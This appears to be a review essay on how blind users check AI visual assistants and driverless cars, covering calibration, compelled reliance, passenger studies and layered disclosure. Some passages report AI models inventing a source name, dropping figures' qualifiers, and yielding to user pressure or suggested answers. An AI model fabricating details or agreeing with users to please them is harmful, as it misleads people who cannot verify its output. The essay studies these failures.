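Anyone can check a weather forecast by seeing whether it rained. But the woman's signal may come from the same app that misread the label. A man would say he is honest whether or not he is, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recalls that the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to find out by asking him.

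A warning from an app can be more useful than that man's answer, even though the app produced it, if it comes up more often when the reading is wrong. But she can't learn from the app whether it does. The encyclopedia describes a case by the philosopher Jonathan Vogel in which a driver, Roxanne, wants to find out if her fuel gauge is reliable. Whenever it reads "full", she notes that it reads "full" and that the tank is full, without ever looking in the tank. After many such notes, she concludes that the gauge is accurate. A blind user does much the same when she counts every reading she never had reason to doubt as a success.

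People can avoid this circle with an app, because someone who sees the labels can test it, though some philosophers think they cannot avoid it with their most basic sources of belief, such as perception and memory. Forecasters keep records of how their forecasts turned out, and Richardson notes that they can use these to correct biased probabilities. If it rains after only half of the forecasts that gave a 70% chance of rain, those forecasts should have given 50%. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026), a proposed procedure for accountants who use AI, would require an independent evaluation on reference cases before anyone could call a confidence figure "calibrated". Neither a model's own statement of confidence nor the probabilities it gives to its words would be enough.

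Some evidence suggests that such caution is necessary. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, had 19 students judge whether a model's answers to competition maths problems were right. The students were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. In larger tests, with other AI models as judges, Zhu and colleagues reworded the least confident answers to sound unsure. This generally helped the judges no more than making every answer sound unsure, because the models' confidence often didn't show which answers were wrong.

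Outside information did help. For the maths problems, Zhu and colleagues had a model compare each answer with other attempts and point out where they disagreed. For factual questions, they had a stronger model check each claim. The gains were modest, at most 0.09 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the answers came from small models that others have since surpassed. Still, a second source may help someone who can't check more than a more candid tone from the first source would.

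Forecast users also have the advantage of soon finding out what happened. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. People answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the accurate assistants 67% of the time and the inaccurate ones 21%. Without that feedback, they went along with the accurate assistants 38% of the time and the inaccurate ones 48%.

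These people had only five conversations to judge by, but they could think the questions through for themselves, and they still couldn't tell a good adviser from a bad one. A blind user who relies on an assistant to read labels has less to go on. She can use a signal as she would a forecast only if other people have tested it and she has reason to believe them.

### Compelled reliance

Elavsky and Bearfield (2025), in *Playing telephone with generative models*, object to leaving the problem with the user. They use the social model of disability, which locates disability in the barriers around a person rather than in their body. An AI system that gives people no adequate way to test what it tells them creates what they call a "verification disability". Sighted people can have it too, such as when one automated system passes its results to another and nobody can inspect them.

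The result is "compelled reliance", in which users have no reasonable alternative to trusting the system entirely. Telling them to trust it less is poor advice because it gives them nothing else to rely on. Elavsky and Bearfield add that people who consistently distrust a mostly correct system end up worse off than people who consistently trust it. This is true in the invented example, where the total loss is 100 from asking about everything and 80 from accepting everything, but it stops being true once the loss from an error is more than 10 times the loss from asking.

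The example also shows that an accurate signal can become useless to someone who has little choice but to rely on the assistant. Suppose it is midnight, the woman's sister is the only person she can ring, and asking her now means a loss of 4 instead of 1. Accepting a flagged reading carries a 44% chance of losing 8, which is an average loss of 3.5. She therefore loses less on average by accepting even the flagged readings, so the signal no longer affects what she should do, though it is as accurate as before.

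A warning therefore needs to come with something she can do, such as taking another photograph or, if it is safe to wait, leaving the tablet until morning. Another photograph helps only if the first one caused the error, and the participants in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* often could not tell a bad photo from a bad prediction.

Many blind users already double-check medicines and leave less important things unchecked, so it is too strong to say they are forced to rely entirely on an AI assistant. *More Than Just Access* connects their ability to judge independently to non-visual cues, which a system may or may not provide. On that view, designers can reduce how far these users are forced to rely on the assistant.

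### The repeated-description test

Elavsky and Bearfield illustrated their argument with a version of telephone, the game in which players whisper a message from one to the next. They started with a bar chart that Elavsky made in 2017, which compared how much money Americans lose each year to different kinds of theft. They asked a model to describe the chart, then opened a new chat and asked for a chart based on that description. They repeated these steps with each new chart. The models they used were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic.

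The chart put wage theft (pay that employers illegally withhold) at ">19" billion dollars because the true figure was unknown and 19 was the lowest estimate. ChatGPT and Claude soon dropped the "greater than" sign, changing the figure to 19.1 and 19 respectively. Claude's figures for larceny and robbery also drifted, from 5.3 to 5.5 and from 0.34 to 0.5, probably because one of its charts had no numbers on the bars.

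The chart also misprinted the initials of one source, the Economic Policy Institute, as "EPF" instead of "EPI". Elavsky and Bearfield write that both models immediately corrected this without mentioning it, but in the transcripts ChatGPT's first description repeats "EPF", and only Claude's gives the institute's proper name. When Elavsky and Bearfield later asked for a description for a blind person, both models called the source the "Economic Policy Foundation", a name they had made up to fit the initials.

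A blind reader could have caught one of the errors. In its second description, Claude wrote that wage theft cost "more than triple" the other crimes combined, but it gave the totals as 19 billion and 13.5 billion, a ratio of about 1.4. Nothing in the text would have revealed the missing sign or the invented foundation.

Elavsky and Bearfield then tested what a blind user could learn by questioning Claude. They told it that its description of the original chart was inaccurate, and it replied that the tallest bar seemed to run off the edge of the image. When they said that there were still errors, it dropped the claim. After they said they were blind and couldn't point the errors out, it offered to list what it was unsure of. The list included the layout of the bars, and its description had failed to mention that they grew downwards. The things it said it could clearly see included the source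 "FBI, EPI", although the chart reads "EPF".

The list was useful, if imperfect, but it came only in reply to the sixth message. The first message said that Claude's description was wrong, which a blind user could not have known.

Elavsky and Bearfield say that their test was not a controlled experiment and that they set out to provoke failures. They used only one chart, and errors can build up over a chain of descriptions more than in a single one. Both models' first descriptions gave all five amounts correctly, so a blind person who asked once would have got the right numbers. The test shows what kinds of error can pass unnoticed but doesn't measure how often they occur.

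For charts, Elavsky and Bearfield recommend some older, slower methods, including asking a friend, turning the data into sound and reading the table of numbers behind the chart. A blind reader can look up the wage-theft figure in the table and find the "greater than" sign in front of it, if whoever made the table kept the sign.

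## What blind passengers say about driverless cars

Blind people who take taxis rely on a driver whose work they can't check, because they can't see the road or the street where the driver lets them out. Several groups of researchers have asked blind people how they feel about relying on a driverless car instead.

### A simulated ride

For their 2025 study, Ma and colleagues brought together 16 blind and low-vision people from one city, in six groups of up to three. The participants' average age was 56. Seven were totally blind, and none had lost their sight recently.

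Each group met for about two and a half hours. They first spent half an hour talking about travel and driverless cars, and heard an audio-described promotional video from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. In the video, the head of a San Francisco organisation for blind people explains why she rides with Waymo. The group then rode in an eight-seat people mover for 50 minutes on city streets, highways and roundabouts. A human driver never spoke to the passengers, so that the ride would feel like one in an automated vehicle. The passengers said aloud what they noticed and what they would want to know. Finally, they spent 50 minutes in a laboratory handling objects that represented different kinds of touch feedback, including a small vibrating motor, a heat pad and some Play-Doh.

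Three researchers labelled 591 segments from more than 15 hours of recordings and grouped them into four themes: current difficulties with travel, trust, needs during the ride, and the use of voice and touch. The segments come from only 16 people, and Ma and colleagues mostly report that "some" or "several" participants held a view, without giving numbers.

### What passengers meant by faith

Participants used the word "faith" for the trust they already placed in other people. "We hand over trust to somebody else every day," said a 61-year-old man who had been fully blind for 20 years. He thought sighted people would find a driverless car harder because they weren't used to doing that. Another man said of ordinary ride-hailing that "if we can't see the driver, it might as well be driverless".

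Ma and colleagues regard this faith as a strategy and not as naivety. People who can't drive still have to get to work and to the doctor, and years of getting into strangers' cars have taught them how to live with the uncertainty. (The faith in Muir and Moray's questionnaire was narrower.)

Some of what the participants described is closer to reliance than to trust, as Lee and See define the terms. A woman who gets into a stranger's car because no bus goes to her clinic is relying on the driver, whether or not she trusts his driving. The video may also have made the groups more optimistic, since they had just heard a blind woman recommend the service.

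Their trust also had limits. One man said that after something has gone wrong once or twice, he asks himself, "do I really need to go out today", though he was talking about his own confidence, which he could lose without thinking any worse of drivers. Another participant said of a driverless car that "you'd have to build up a confidence and trust in it", which suggests that their trust was not yet high.

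Earlier interviews suggest that people often keep riding after bad experiences. *Supporting People with Vision Impairments in Automated Vehicles* (Brewer and Ellison, 2020) summarises several studies, including Robin Brewer and Vaishnav Kameswaran's interviews with 16 visually impaired Uber and Lyft users recruited around Detroit. One driver left a passenger five doors from home at night, and the passenger couldn't tell whether it was the wrong block or the wrong street. Another driver wanted to drop a man on a highway. Both passengers still used the services.

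Only one of the 16 described following the route on his phone to check that the driver was going the best way. Another thought this unnecessary because he believed, though he wasn't certain, that Uber drivers earn more by taking extra passengers than by making detours. A third trusted the company's background checks. Neither reason depends on watching the driver, so a blind passenger can use them as well as anyone. But the phone did offer a way to check the route, and most of these passengers apparently felt no need to use it.

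In the same project, 17 visually impaired people took an Uber to a park in Florida, and 15 said they had felt safe. They also had two-way radios and knew that a researcher was following them in another car, which may have influenced their answers as much as the Uber ride itself did.

### When there is no driver to blame

Ma and colleagues cite earlier studies in which Uber passengers who had a bad ride tended to blame the individual driver and keep using the service. Passengers in a driverless car have nobody to blame, so Ma and colleagues worry that one unexplained manoeuvre, such as a sudden stop, might turn them against the whole system.

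They offer this as a concern, not a finding, and such a passenger would not obviously be mistaken. One careless Uber driver is weak evidence about the next. But if every car in a fleet runs the same software, a fault in one may well be a fault in all, so she has a good reason to trust the whole fleet less. She would be wrong to do so if the car had braked because a child ran into the road.

Participants wanted the car to explain such events. One woman said that if it braked hard, she would like to be able to ask it, "what just happened?" The man who spoke of handing over trust every day remembered a companion telling him that someone had pulled out in front of them, which he found very helpful.

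His companion, however, had looked at the road, whereas a car that explains its own braking is reporting on itself. If the car brakes for a shadow and then announces that a cyclist swerved, a blind passenger will feel reassured and regain trust in the car when she shouldn't.

The same man wanted to call Aira, a service whose staff describe a blind person's surroundings over a video link, and have them look through the car's own camera. This would partly get round the problem, because Aira's staff would depend on the camera but not on the software that decided to brake.

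### What passengers wanted to know

The participants' wishes fall into three layers in Ma and colleagues' account: safety, connection and control.

Passengers' safety concerns were mostly about getting in and out of the car. One man had trouble with robotaxis that honk to help people find them, because the honking stopped before he had worked out where it was coming from. Another feared walking into a door that had opened automatically. A woman wanted to know how she would get out after a crash if the doors were locked. During the ride, people worried more about how the car drove than about mechanical failure, and smooth driving or the click of an indicator reassured them.

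Connection meant keeping track of the journey. Participants wanted to know street names, turns, the time remaining and the reason for anything unexpected. Control meant having a say in larger decisions. Few expected to steer, but participants wanted the car to offer another route if there was an accident ahead, and to let them choose.

The order of these layers may partly reflect how the sessions went. Everyone raised safety immediately. Connection came up later, during the ride, and some people talked about control when the researchers prompted them. A passenger on her usual route to work might care about a delay before she thought about the doors.

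Participants were also firm about what they did not want. "We want the information on demand," one said. "We don't want it constantly." A man with very little sight objected to being told that there was a bicycle at six o'clock, because "it's almost like it's mocking me". Hearing about things he could no longer see and could do nothing about reminded him of what he had lost. He felt much the same about a seat that would vibrate when a lorry was near, since he could do nothing about the lorry.

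Not everyone agreed. One man enjoyed hearing his partner mention that workers were pulling a building down, because it made him feel part of the trip. Another suggested a "tourist mode" that people could switch on when they wanted commentary.

A larger survey also suggests that not everyone shares the objection to bicycles. Fink, Alsamsam and colleagues (2023), in *Give us something to chauffeur it*, asked 187 American users of ride-hailing services what they would want from a driverless service. Only 17 were legally blind, but 12 of them wanted information about pedestrians and 12 wanted to hear about their surroundings. Across the whole sample, 89% wanted to know how far along the route they were and 81% about changes in the car's behaviour.

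Only 22% of Fink and colleagues' respondents wanted help getting in and out of the car, which Ma and colleagues' participants had raised first. The difference is probably because most of Fink and colleagues' respondents had mild vision loss. All but one wore glasses or contact lenses, and just two used a white cane. Of the 17 legally blind respondents, 9 wanted that help.

The two studies do agree about control. In the survey, about 42% of respondents wanted to give input to a human driver and about 42% to an automated one, although respondents were much less interested in small talk with an automated driver.

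Ma and colleagues recommend that a car automatically tell a passenger whatever she can act on and give other information only when she asks. This is a form of layered disclosure with a clear rule for the first message. However, the second layer only helps if the passenger knows there is something to ask about. She will ask about a hard stop because she felt it, but on an unfamiliar route she may not be able to tell that a turn was wrong, so she may not ask about it.

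### A preference and not yet an effect

Ma and colleagues conclude that "layered information delivery supports [blind and low-vision] users' values and affirms their dignity". But nobody in the study received information in layers. The driver was silent, and the passengers talked about what they would like to hear. No group was given more information than another, or given it in a different order, so the study can't show how layering affects trust.

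The study provides even less evidence about reliance. Participants knew that a person was driving, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, so if they were calm on the highway, they may have just trusted the driver. They also had no decisions by the car to accept or reject. The 16 participants know best what would annoy or insult them, and designers should listen to them about that, but interviews can't establish whether layers would help them rely on a car at the right times.

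To test that, researchers must vary the information, as *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments* (2026) does with videos of automated rides.

### Whether blind people trust driverless cars

Not every study has found high initial trust. *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments* cites one paper that describes blind people's trust in automated vehicles as low, and another in which 65% of participants worried about the cars' reliability. For *Exploring the Needs, Preferences, and Concerns of Persons with Visual Impairments*, Brinkley, Huff and colleagues (2020) surveyed 516 people and held focus groups with 38. They found optimism about mobility but also concerns about how companies would implement the technology.

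For *Willingness of People Who Are Blind to Accept Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Bennett, Vijaygopal and Kottasz asked 211 blind people to say whatever came to mind about driverless vehicles. Software sorted the answers by the words that tended to occur together. On average, hope for a freer life made up 37% of an answer, scepticism 24%, fears about safety 21% and cost 18%. One person had always dreamt of driving, and another wrote, "The idea scares me stiff."

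People who dwelt on safety were less willing to travel in a driverless car. Scepticism had no significant effect on willingness, even though it included plain statements of distrust. This may be partly because some of the distrust was not about driving. The sceptic whom Bennett and colleagues quote at length expected manufacturers and officials to forget blind people, as they had before. Someone who believes that could still be glad to use a driverless car if one became available to them.

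Kacperski, Kutzner and Vogel (2024), in *Comparing autonomous vehicle acceptance of German residents with and without visual impairments*, surveyed 114 visually impaired people and 117 others. The visually impaired group viewed driverless cars more favourably, rating them 5.36 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.86 for the others. Hopes for independence and better safety accounted for much of the gap. However, none of the respondents had experience of driverless cars. An association for blind people had also recruited the visually impaired group through its online networks, so enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

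These results conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers asked about different things. A blind person may think that driverless cars would transform her life, doubt that they are reliable, and still plan to use them because she would otherwise have to stay at home. She will appear enthusiastic in a survey about benefits and distrustful in one about reliability, and in an interview she may talk about faith.

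Blind passengers' distrust may also fade after a ride. *An Open Road Evaluation of a Self-Driving Vehicle Human–Machine Interface* (Brinkley, Posadas and colleagues, 2019) tested an interface for visually impaired riders on a simulated self-driving trip. Bennett and colleagues report that the trip reduced distrust among the 20 blind participants. Their added trust was not necessarily justified, because accidents are rare even with bad drivers, so one uneventful trip is weak evidence of safety.

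### Riders of robotaxis in service

Some blind people now ride in driverless cars. *Navigating Toward AI* (Heydarian, Whistler and Silverman, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,735 American adults that the American Foundation for the Blind conducted between July and October 2025. Of the blind and low-vision respondents, 74% thought it important for companies to develop driverless cars, compared with 41% of sighted respondents.

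Only 35 of the blind and low-vision respondents had ridden in a driverless car. Of these, 49% said the experience had been fully accessible, against 75% of sighted riders. They had trouble finding the car, missed spoken or other audible cues, and got out in the wrong places. One said the turn-by-turn directions "worked sometimes and sometimes not". A rider whose eyesight Heydarian and colleagues don't specify complained that the car would occasionally "slam on the brakes for no apparent reason", the kind of event that Ma and colleagues' participants wanted explained.

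Another rider had ended up far from the right destination "more times than I can count", and complaining had changed nothing. The rider evidently kept using the cars, at least for a while. This is only one case, but it suggests that people may put up with repeated failures even when they have no driver to blame.

Newspaper accounts are more positive. *Blind Waymo users revel in the joy of riding alone* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, describes Ruben Brunt, 28, who sometimes travels for an hour just to ride in a Waymo. When he couldn't find his car one day, he pressed a button in the app to make the car play a melody and walked towards the sound. The melody is close to the continuous noise that one of Ma and colleagues' participants had asked for.

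The riders in the article mostly talk about not having a driver. Sarah Funes likes being alone and not having to talk to anyone. Claire Stanley, who has a guide dog, has had to "battle" for human drivers to pick her up. *I am blind. Self-driving cars like Waymo give people like me independence* (Stanley, 2025), a letter to the *Washington Post*, had already described ordering a ride as "a source of profound anxiety" because she never knew whether the driver would accept her.

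Stanley doesn't need much faith in software to choose a driverless car, because she is comparing it with a human driver who may leave her on the pavement. She can prefer the car even if it isn't especially good at explaining what it is doing.

The people quoted may not be representative of blind passengers. Stanley works for the American Council of the Blind, which gives Waymo feedback. The Star reports that Waymo has given money to some of the organisations it works with and uses blind riders' stories in its publicity. People who tried a robotaxi once and hated it are also less likely to appear in an article about how enjoyable the rides are.

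Companies differ in how much information their cars give passengers. On a promotional page, Waymo quotes a blind rider who liked hearing every turn announced. Evinced, an accessibility company, describes a ride that Lucy Greco, who is blind, took in a Zoox robotaxi. She got in and waited for instructions, but the car gave no spoken cue about where to sit or how to start the trip. The start button was large and brightly lit, which did not help her. A second layer of information would not have helped either until she had one short message telling her what to do.

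### Passengers and users of assistants

A passenger makes one large decision, whether to ride. After that, the car chooses its speed, its lane and its gaps in the traffic, and she can't accept some of these choices and reject others. At most, she may be able to change the route or end the trip. Brewer and Ellison describe a focus group in which one participant insisted that if the car starts behaving erratically, "you should at least be able to stop the thing".

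The woman with the medicine bottle decides whether to rely on each answer, so she can accept what her app tells her about the soup and reject what it tells her about the tablets. Information about a particular answer can therefore change what she does with it. By contrast, much of what a passenger hears during a ride can only change how they feel about it or whether they ride again. A car company could reasonably count calmer passengers as a success, but calmer users may be a worse result for an assistant that misreads labels.

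This affects how far the passengers' dislike of useless detail carries over. They judged information by whether they could act on it. Hearing about a lorry in the next lane doesn't help a passenger who can't steer, but if the woman hears that there is glare on the medicine label, she can tilt the bottle and try again, or ask someone. A designer who concluded from these interviews only that blind people want to hear less might leave out the sentence about glare.

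Passengers also find out about more mistakes than the woman using the app does. They feel a hard stop, and on familiar roads, Ma and colleagues' participants could follow the route by the car's movements and sounds. A passenger taken to the wrong place will often discover it, though perhaps only after the car has driven off. Bad experiences can therefore reduce her trust in the car. The woman may feel nothing when her app misreads a dose, so her trust in it may survive any number of such errors.

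The two situations are most alike at the end of the ride. The car announces that the passenger has arrived, and she has to decide whether to believe it and get out. One participant in Ma and colleagues' study wanted to know whether the car would stop on the driveway, across it, or at the path to the front door. A passenger's phone may confirm the street but may not be accurate enough to tell her door from one five doors down. If the car has had to stop on the wrong side of the road, it needs to tell her before she opens the car door.

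## How people check AI assistants and use extra information

Blind people check AI assistants in practical ways. For *Misfitting With AI*, researchers interviewed 26 blind people in the autumn of 2023 about how they find errors. All of them used Seeing AI, but only seven used Be My AI, so many of their examples come from older apps that read text aloud or name an object but can't answer questions. Studies from 2026 describe much the same methods with newer assistants.

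### Checks that bring in other evidence

Touch and hearing are the quickest checks, taking seconds and not depending on the AI system. One participant's app described something as "possibly ice pop or possibly ice cream bar", but the participant felt the cellophane and knew it was a three-pack of corn on the cob. Another shakes cans, because beans and tomatoes sound different. A third doubted an app that called a shirt light blue, because the material felt like that of the lavender one. However, these checks identify an object and not what is printed on it. The woman with the medicine bottle may know her tablets by the shape of the bottle, but she can't tell by touch whether they are 100 or 200 milligrams.

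People use background knowledge to catch errors that sound implausible. When an app reads a web address as ending in "dot corn", people know it means "dot com", and one participant worked out that "Heetos" were Cheetos. A participant in Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' study asked for the expiry date on a bag of salad, heard "February 2024", and knew it "couldn't be that old".

Knowledge helps much less when the error is plausible. Seeing AI once gave a participant in *Misfitting With AI* a deadline of October 1st for some paperwork. The date on the form was "10/01", which stood for 10 January, but 1 October was a plausible deadline too. Knowledge can also make people doubt a correct answer. One teacher was suspicious when an app described a vending machine in the staff room, because they had never come across one in a staff room before. Another teacher confirmed that it was there.

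People sometimes test an answer by acting on it. The same teacher asked Be My AI to read the extension number on a work phone, rang it and got the school counsellor. This is a good check because a wrong number does little harm, but nobody should check a dose of medicine this way. A participant in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues also found an error by acting on the answer, but his was a misread aeroplane seat number, which he discovered during boarding.

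Barcodes let people check an AI's description against information from outside the photograph. A participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* scans the barcode first and, if the result is "Beans", checks that the AI also describes a can of beans. Somebody else wrote the record linked to the barcode, so it isn't affected if the AI misreads the picture. But the user has to find the barcode. One person in *Misfitting With AI* spent about six minutes looking for one on a product from a Mexican shop, and then the app didn't recognise it. A barcode also doesn't usually include the expiry date of the particular packet.

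A sighted person can check almost anything visible, and blind people have found ways to ask for less of that person's time. One participant asks the driver who picks them up what colour their shirt is. Another asked their father exactly where to point the camera on a utility bill. The amount is always in the same place, so his answer can make every later bill easier to read. But often there is nobody to ask. In Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' diary study, participants were alone in 67% of their interactions with the app.

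### Asking an AI system again

Many people check an app by using it again. One participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* takes three or four pictures from different angles: "If it says 'bottle' three times, then I believe it." But errors across pictures may well have a common cause, such as a lamp that throws glare on the same digit each time, and then three matching answers may be hardly better than one. If the errors were independent, and each picture had a one-in-ten chance of being misread, all three would be misread only once in 1,000 times.

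A new photograph can help a lot when the first one was bad. When the information that participants in Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' study wanted was missing from their photographs or unreadable, taking more photographs solved the problem in 66% of cases. Bottles were harder to photograph, and one woman never got a clear picture even after trying many angles and distances and asking the app how to improve it.

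Asking again about the same photograph gives the user less evidence, especially if she suggests the answer. When Be My AI gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90, one man asked, "Does the price actually say $69.99?" The app then gave the right price, but Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had re-examined the image or simply agreed with him. Asking for the price again without proposing one would have been safer.

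Assistants don't always change their answers when users question them, either. A participant in *Misfitting With AI* asked Be My AI whether the "hiking pole" in a photograph was really a white cane, and the app still called it a hiking pole. The participant knew what the object was, but someone who didn't might have taken the repeated answer as a sign that it was right.

Other people compare several apps. *Everyday Uncertainty* (Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues, 2025) describes AI tools as part of a wider network of apps and human helpers that blind people use to get information. Disagreement between apps is a useful warning, but it doesn't show which app is wrong. One person photographed a room with two apps and was unsure whether an object was a clock or a hat. Two apps can also make the same mistake, so agreement doesn't prove they are right. Sometimes no other app can check the answer.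 One participant noticed that Be My AI had put the buttons on a grill in the wrong order, but couldn't check with Seeing AI because the buttons had symbols instead of words.

Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), who study image descriptions for blind people, call comparing tools and consulting sighted people "often time-consuming and impractical". Someone who checks every answer with several apps and then a friend would do better to ask the friend first.

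### Deciding what to check

People check AI assistants selectively, mostly based on how serious an error would be. The 19 people interviewed for *More Than Just Access* were happy to use AI to draft emails but preferred a person for financial or medical information, or for information critical to navigation. A participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* calls a human volunteer if an app is "acting weird" about a document or money.

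This is sensible and close to the forecasters' rule of taking a precaution when the likely loss justifies it. But *More Than Just Access* points out that it relies on people knowing in advance which answers will matter. The ingredients on a packet of biscuits seem unimportant until a guest with a nut allergy eats one. It also relies on people having some idea of how likely an error is, which they can easily misjudge.

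People are probably most likely to misjudge an AI assistant's accuracy when it reads printed text. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues found that participants checked text less often than descriptions or object locations, and generally accepted it if it fitted their expectations. One woman trusted what the app read from packages because she assumed that "the app would not invent information". Some others were warier, and one man didn't trust the app to read text at all.

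Her assumption may come from older apps, whose typical mistakes were obviously garbled words like "Heetos". An assistant built on a language model can give a wrong cooking time in a fluent sentence, as the one in the diary study did. A few participants in Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' study accepted wrong readings of things they had difficulty checking, such as microwave panels and washing-machine knobs.

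Blaming the photograph can also stop people from doubting the app. One participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* said, "It's garbage in, garbage out," and gave bad lighting and holding the camera too close or too far away as examples. The paper calls this a "self-blame bias" and argues that it protects the AI system from scrutiny.

The word "bias" is a little unfair, since the photograph often is the problem, and retaking it is then the right thing to do. But if the app misreads a good photograph, and the user takes another and hears the same wrong answer, she has more reason to believe it. To avoid this, an app would have to report separately on the picture and on its reading of it. For example, it could tell her that the label is in focus and fully in view but that the first digit is uncertain.

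### Scepticism and high ratings

In some of this research, blind users sound very sceptical. Most of the participants in *Misfitting With AI* would advise a beginner to explore the apps, and one added, "Don't rely on them. Find their strengths and weaknesses." *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it* (Johnson, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on focus groups with disabled people, has the same attitude in its title.

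Other results suggest a good deal of trust. Participants in the diary study gave only 26 of their 446 completed entries one of the two lowest trust ratings, although more than a fifth of the app's replies to answerable questions contained something false. These figures aren't directly comparable because an entry could include several questions or none. Still, people must have given ordinary or high ratings to many entries that contained errors.

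Experience might explain part of the difference, but it doesn't seem to be enough. One of Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' participants, who was using this kind of assistant for the first time, said, "I don't have a problem trusting AI." The researchers suggest that such trust is common before people learn which errors to expect. But everyone in the diary study had used these apps before, and Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues describe them all as expert users.

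Someone who has mentally corrected a hundred garbled words has learned that the app makes mistakes, but may also have wrongly concluded that mistakes are easy to spot. One participant in *Misfitting With AI* said that correcting garbled words had become "like second nature". This skill doesn't help with a wrong dose or date, which looks just like a right one.

The choice of participants could also have affected the findings. More than 300 people answered the recruitment survey for *Misfitting With AI*. The researchers contacted about 50, partly to get a diverse group, and interviewed the 26 who scheduled a meeting. All 26 used visual assistance apps at least weekly, so the study leaves out people who use them only occasionally and people who distrusted them so much that they gave them up. It is hard to say which omission matters more. Before the interview, the researchers asked each participant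 for examples of output they felt confident, unsure or doubtful about, so participants arrived with errors in mind.

The most convincing explanation is that interviewers asked people about AI in general, while the diary study asked them to rate the information they had just received. A person can distrust an app in general and still accept most of its answers. One participant in *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (2025), an early report on the diary study, "never fully trusted the app" and called this "a personal policy", but the average trust rating in that report was 3.75 out of 5.

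Many of those answers also deserved to be accepted. In an earlier diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, only 32% of an older model's descriptions were fully accurate, and participants rated their trust at 2.43 out of 4, about halfway up the scale. The newer model's descriptions were nearly all accurate, and trust rose to about two-thirds of the way up. Trust therefore seems to have roughly followed the quality of the descriptions. But participants gave a single rating for the whole exchange, so we can't tell whether they trusted the less accurate follow-up replies less.

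People can also rate an app too generously. In Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' laboratory, ten people practised giving the app one-word feedback while looking for an exit door. Eight gave praise such as "helpful" or "great", including one who had not managed to find the door from the app's answers alone. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues think participants may have wanted to stay positive about the technology they were testing.

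### Whether people ask for more

Layered disclosure depends on people opening the later layers. People often did so in the diary study, asking follow-up questions in 68% of entries. In Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' diaries, only 10% of interactions ended with the app's first answer, and in nearly all of those the user said the answer had met their goal.

These figures probably overstate how often people would go further on their own. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues kept the first description short to encourage questions, paid participants $100, and sent them daily reminders to use the app. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues paid $300 and asked people to experiment with ways of guiding the app.

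People asked some of the follow-up questions more to get past the first layer than to explore a deeper one. Be My AI wouldn't let them ask a question with their first photograph, so they had to listen to a general description before they could ask what they wanted to know. One woman said, roughly, that she has a question before she takes a picture. In these diaries, the app's answers had a median length of 160 words per interaction, and users' input had a median of 10.

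People also had reasons to stop early. Participants in the diary study were less likely to start a conversation when they were in public, where others might hear them, or when they only wanted a quick overview. One found getting all the information "like pulling teeth". A participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* wanted a short description and an option to say "tell me more", because "I don't want a paragraph every time."

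ImageExplorer, an iPhone app, provides a test of whether people use extra information with less encouragement from researchers. The University of Michigan describes the app as combining exploration by touch with layers of information about an image. In a 2022 experiment, exploring images this way made blind people more sceptical of mistaken captions. The researchers then released the app in Apple's App Store. *ImageExplorer Deployment* (2024) reports that 371 users uploaded 651 images and explored them 694 times over 12 months.

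That is fewer than two images per person in a year. A few keen users often account for much of an app's use, so many people may have tried it once and not come back. The paper notes that touch interfaces with several layers may take longer to explore and demand more mental effort. The totals don't show how many layers people opened, and someone who tried the app on one photograph may have explored that photograph thoroughly. But they suggest that even if a design works in a laboratory, people may not use it regularly.

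Even people who are eager to ask questions may not know what to ask. In *Beyond Being Accurate* (Kim, Oskiper and colleagues, 2026), 10 blind and low-vision people listened to a short description of a 3D computer model, such as a figurine, and asked as many questions as they liked. Sighted researchers played the AI assistant and answered from prepared scripts. The participants rebuilt the model in clay and then asked for one change to it, as if instructing an AI system.

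The participants could usually form a general impression of the model, but they consistently lacked the information to specify the change. They hadn't asked about some of the relevant features because they didn't know those features existed. The study involved only 10 people, most of whom had never done any 3D modelling, and designing an object is harder than reading a label. But the woman with the medicine bottle is just as unlikely to ask about glare if she doesn't know it is there.

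Some people don't want reliability information even when they know they could have it. Participants in *Misfitting With AI* disagreed about whether apps should say how confident they are. One thought that hearing "80% accurate" would save time because they would know to find a reader. Another wanted the app to mark where in a document the doubtful text was. A third said that an app was either working or not, and added, "I got too much stuff going on." A fourth objected that an app can't calculate its accuracy without the original document to check its reading against. That objection is fair when an app estimates its own accuracy, but it doesn't apply when outsiders have tested the app.

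### Layers in other products

Designers of other products have used layered disclosure for years, calling it "progressive disclosure". Springer and Whittaker (2019), in *Progressive Disclosure*, studied it with a program that rated how positive or negative people's writing about their own experiences was. Users expected a version that gave feedback as they wrote to perform better than one that gave only an overall rating, but they no longer thought so after trying it. The running feedback seems to have distracted them and upset their simple ideas about how the program worked.

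Springer and Whittaker concluded that people may benefit from simplified feedback at first, even if it hides possible errors, with more detail later. That may be good advice for their program, because its users knew how they felt and could tell when its assessment was wrong, but it would be risky for an app that reads medicine labels to people who can't see them.

Privacy policies give a clearer warning about layering. A layered policy puts a short summary in front of the full legal text. *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats* (McDonald, Reeder and colleagues, 2009) asked 749 internet users questions about companies' policies in different formats. People given layered policies answered faster but less accurately than people given ordinary ones. This may be because a short summary leaves things out, and people who don't find an answer there guess instead of reading on.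 However, privacy policies are unusually dull, and someone about to take a medicine has more reason to keep reading.

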